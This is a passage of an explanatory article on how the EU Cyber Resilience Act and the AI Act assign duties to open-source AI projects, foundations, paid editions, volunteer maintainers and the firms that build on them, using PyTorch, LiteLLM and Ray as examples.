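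The EU has not moved the Cyber Resilience Act's dates, although it has postponed parts of the AI Act. The European Commission confirmed both dates in July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, and reporting began on schedule.

There is some disagreement about when stewards must start reporting. *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), from OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security project, gives December 2027 as the start date for all of their duties. The Act's text supports this, because stewards' reporting duties come from Article 24, while the reporting rules that took effect early are in Article 14, which covers manufacturers.

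The malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October illustrates the timetable. An incident is severe if it can put malicious code into a product or onto its users' systems, and this one did. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC. If the company counts as a manufacturer, its early warning was due by about 13:00 on 22 October, the fuller notification by the same time on 24 October, and the final report by about 24 November. Companies send these reports to authorities, not the public, and there seems to be no public record of whether LiteLLM sent any.

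The deadline depends on when a company "becomes aware". The Commission considers a company aware once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The reporting platform does not yet record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so companies need to keep their own evidence of it.

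### A foundation that hosts PyTorch

The Linux Foundation is probably the steward of PyTorch. This is a fairly safe inference from the definition, because the foundation provides lasting support for software that companies use commercially. OpenSSF already presents itself and the Linux Foundation as stewards for their projects. In *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, the German open-source cooperative OSADL considers similar bodies such as the Apache Software Foundation "very probably" stewards. It is less clear whether the legal duties fall on the Linux Foundation itself or on a separate legal entity it set up for PyTorch.

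A steward needs a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. This requirement is modest, but most of the AI projects in Alpha-Omega's audit had not published even a policy for reporting flaws.

The reporting duty may be narrow. A steward must report exploited vulnerabilities only "to the extent that" it is involved in developing the software. PyTorch's foundation could argue that it isn't much involved, because it is separate from the project's maintainers. Under the Act's preamble, however, steering a project's development counts as a form of support.

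A steward must report severe incidents only if they affect systems it provides for development. The foundation would therefore have to report a break-in at the build and test system it plans to share between its projects. It probably would not have had to report the malicious torchtriton package of 2022, because the attacker uploaded it to PyPI, which a different foundation runs.

Meta's employees write much of PyTorch, but contributing to the library does not make Meta responsible for it. Meta still counts as the manufacturer of any product it sells that contains PyTorch.

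### A company with free and paid editions

A company that sells a paid edition of its open library is a manufacturer of that edition. Its legal role for the free edition is much harder to determine. Fermigier found that the English and French versions of the Act, which have equal legal force, conflict on this point.

The English text of the Act defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer". Under a strict reading, a company that manufactures any product can't be a steward of anything. The French text defines a steward as a legal person other than *the* manufacturer, so a company could be the steward of one product and the manufacturer of another, but not both for the same product.

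The Commission's guidance of July 2026 is more permissive than either version. It allows one company to be the manufacturer of a program's paid edition and the steward of its community edition. The March draft already allowed this, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*. But the guidance is not binding, the Commission can revise it, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

From December 2027, the Act requires manufacturers to distribute available security fixes without delay and normally free of charge. In October, LiteLLM privately fixed a flaw for its enterprise customers. That flaw affected only them, but a future one could affect every user. Withholding a finished fix from free users for weeks could then break the rule if LiteLLM were the manufacturer of its free edition, though the rule would not apply if it were only the steward.

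The guidance is easiest to apply when the two editions are separate programs. If a company instead puts everything into one package and unlocks the paid features with a licence key, the product would be hard to separate from the community edition, and an authority could reasonably treat the whole package as a product.

### An unpaid maintainer

Someone who maintains a library in their spare time and makes no profit from it has no duties under the Act. This is true even of a chief maintainer. According to OpenSSF (2025), that role does not make someone a steward, and a mature project may have no steward at all.

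A maintainer's legal duties can depend on how they earn money from their work. Accepting donations that cover the cost of the work does not bring them under the Act, and neither does charging for support at cost. The draft *CRA FAQ* (2025) from the ORC Working Group, an open-source group that monitors the law, treats an individual as outside the Act if they earn money without intending to make a profit. A maintainer who starts selling support at a profit may become a manufacturer, with the same duties as a company that has a legal department.

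The Act will still affect maintainers it doesn't cover, because manufacturers must tell them about flaws in their code. Many maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. But a manufacturer that has written a fix must share it too, which should make its report more useful than most. The maintainer does not have to reply or accept the fix.

### A firm that builds on all three

Suppose a firm sells software for searching company documents. The software runs on PyTorch, sends requests through the free edition of LiteLLM, and reads files with a volunteer's library. The firm is the manufacturer of the whole product, so it is responsible for a flaw even if the volunteer wrote the code.

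Before it sells the product, it must exercise "due diligence" over all three components. The preamble suggests several ways to do this:

- The firm can look for the CE mark, which shows that a manufacturer declares its product to meet EU rules. PyTorch will not have one if it only has a steward, because stewards may not use the mark.
- The firm can check whether a component regularly gets security updates.
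- It can search public databases for known vulnerabilities. This would not find a flaw that a developer had copied from another project, or one that the database left out because the maintainers disputed it.
- It can run extra security tests.

The firm then must handle vulnerabilities in every component for the support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A library like vLLM, which releases a new version every two weeks, would release about 130 in five years. If the maintainers do not fix an old version, the firm must upgrade or write the fix itself.

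Fermigier explains that a firm must report an exploited flaw in a library it uses only if its product contains the faulty code and can run it. This limit is sensible because many products include packages whose faulty functions they never call. But the firm has to know what its product can run, and few companies have that information ready within 24 hours.

### Software inventories

The Act requires manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Manufacturers do not have to publish it, but authorities can ask to see it. Authorities may also combine SBOMs from many manufacturers to learn which open-source components Europe depends on most. A funder could use the results to decide which projects to help first.

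The inventory only has to include "top-level" dependencies, the packages that a product uses directly. On a strict reading, a firm that built a product on all 48 projects in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack could list those 48 and leave out the thousands of packages beneath them. For most people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds, the torchtriton package was an indirect dependency of this kind.

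A complete inventory would let a firm quickly check whether it had installed a malicious version of LiteLLM, but it would not have prevented the installation. An ordinary software inventory also can't show that someone changed a model's weights, or that a compiler has started to produce slightly different results.

### The AI Act and open-source components

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. Many of its requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the suppliers will give.

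This rule does not apply to people who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence. A company that builds a hiring system on PyTorch and vLLM therefore cannot use this rule to demand documents or help from their maintainers, but it still has to show that the finished system meets the AI Act's requirements.

Recital 89 of the preamble still encourages open-source developers to document their work, for example with model cards that describe what a model can do. Under another recital, the exemption does not cover components that a company sells or otherwise makes money from, including through paid support, so the paid edition of a library would probably not be exempt.

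The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, does not appear to have changed the exemption for open-source components. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the exemption makes little practical difference until then.

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap when a product is also a high-risk AI system. If the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, authorities will generally treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too. The Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance has to address how that act interacts with other EU laws.

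### Faults that neither law reaches

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a "cyber threat" can exploit. Many faults that matter for AI safety do not fit this definition. The classifications below are inferences, since no court has considered such cases.

| Event | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious library release gets into a product sold in the EU | Covered | Covered if the product is a high-risk system |
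| Attackers take over a Ray cluster that a company uses only for its own research | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| A compiler bug makes a chatbot's answers worse for two weeks | Probably not covered | Probably not covered unless it causes serious harm |
| An image library's safety filter ignores violence | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The compiler bug is the hardest to classify. The Act is meant to protect products against attacks and security failures, and an authority would be stretching it to include an arithmetic mistake that gave users worse answers. But a lawyer could argue that the bug damaged the "integrity" of the product's functions, a word that appears in the Act's definition of a security incident.

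The AI Act is better suited to this problem because it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and able to cope with errors. The provider of software that screens job applicants would be responsible for a compiler bug in it, but the provider of a general chatbot usually would not, even if the bug made the model slightly more likely to give dangerous advice.

The Act leaves a much larger gap in the Ray example. Many victims of the attacks were running Ray internally, which does not count as putting a product on the market. Other EU security rules cover some organisations, such as hospitals and large cloud providers, but may not cover a small AI laboratory. If the Linux Foundation is only Ray's steward, it has no duty to make authentication the default. However, a company that sells a product containing Ray must ship it with secure settings.

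### Policy in the United States

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act and has mainly tried to influence software companies through government purchasing. From 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain a statement from each supplier that it followed secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM.

The budget office withdrew this policy in January 2026. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs, and may still ask for a statement or an inventory. This avoids paperwork for low-risk software, but a supplier may face strict questions from one agency and none from another.

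The main US federal advice on AI supply chains is voluntary. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology added recommendations for generative AI to its guide to secure software development, such as checking where models and training data came from. US agencies have also joined other governments in promoting inventories of the packages in software. Cybersecurity agencies in the G7 countries have proposed that inventories for AI list models and datasets too.

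An AI inventory of this kind could help a company find every product that uses a poisoned model, which an ordinary list of packages can't do. Someone would still have to discover that the model was poisoned.

American companies that sell software products in Europe will need a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of a product's components, by December 2027, whatever the US government decides. Many will probably keep one inventory for both markets, because removing it from the American version would take extra work.

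### What open-source foundations objected to

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2022, open-source organisations feared that it would treat them like companies selling finished products. The main dispute was over the meaning of "commercial activity". The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, warned in 2023 that the draft could make it liable for code it gave away.

The final law answers most of these objections:

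- Hosting packages on an open registry does not by itself count as putting them on the market.
- Individual contributors have no duties for projects they are not responsible for.
- Non-profits can develop open-source software without becoming manufacturers if they use all their surplus for non-profit purposes.
- Foundations can be stewards, a category that the original proposal did not have, and they can't be fined.

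Under the July 2026 guidance, freely available open-source software is generally outside the Act unless someone markets it commercially, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that an industry coalition also won a broader definition of open-source software.

Developers still have practical complaints. Fermigier notes that when the reporting platform opened, companies had to type their reports by hand into about 20 fields and could not attach files. The EU had also not published any of the technical standards that would give manufacturers a simple way to show that they comply. OpenSSF found that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act or unprepared for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*).

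Since 2023, some security experts have objected to the 24-hour reporting deadline, arguing that governments would collect details of unfixed flaws that spies or criminals could steal. The final law reduces this danger by requiring little detail in the first report and letting national teams delay sharing it. Some danger remains because a fuller notification is due within 72 hours, even if there is still no fix.

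The Act can also look too weak. Most open-source projects have no steward, as the ORC Working Group acknowledges in a white paper described in heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Thousands of products may include a volunteer's package that nobody is legally required to maintain. Authorities can ask a steward to cooperate but can't fine it for refusing.

Stricter rules for volunteers would probably make this worse. A maintainer who faced a fine could stop maintaining the library, leaving its users with the same code and nobody to fix it. It makes more sense to put the duty on manufacturers, who earn money from the code and can choose what to include in their products.

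But the Act does not require manufacturers to pay maintainers, so it only partly corrects the incentives that leave shared libraries with too little security work. A hundred manufacturers that use PyTorch may each pay someone to examine it, while the project receives only their bug reports and occasional fixes.

The Act offers a way to share that cost. It lets the Commission set up a voluntary programme for assessing the security of open-source software, and the preamble would let manufacturers or public bodies pay for the assessments. One good assessment of PyTorch could then replace much of the work that a hundred firms would otherwise repeat. As of September 2026, the Commission had not set up such a programme.
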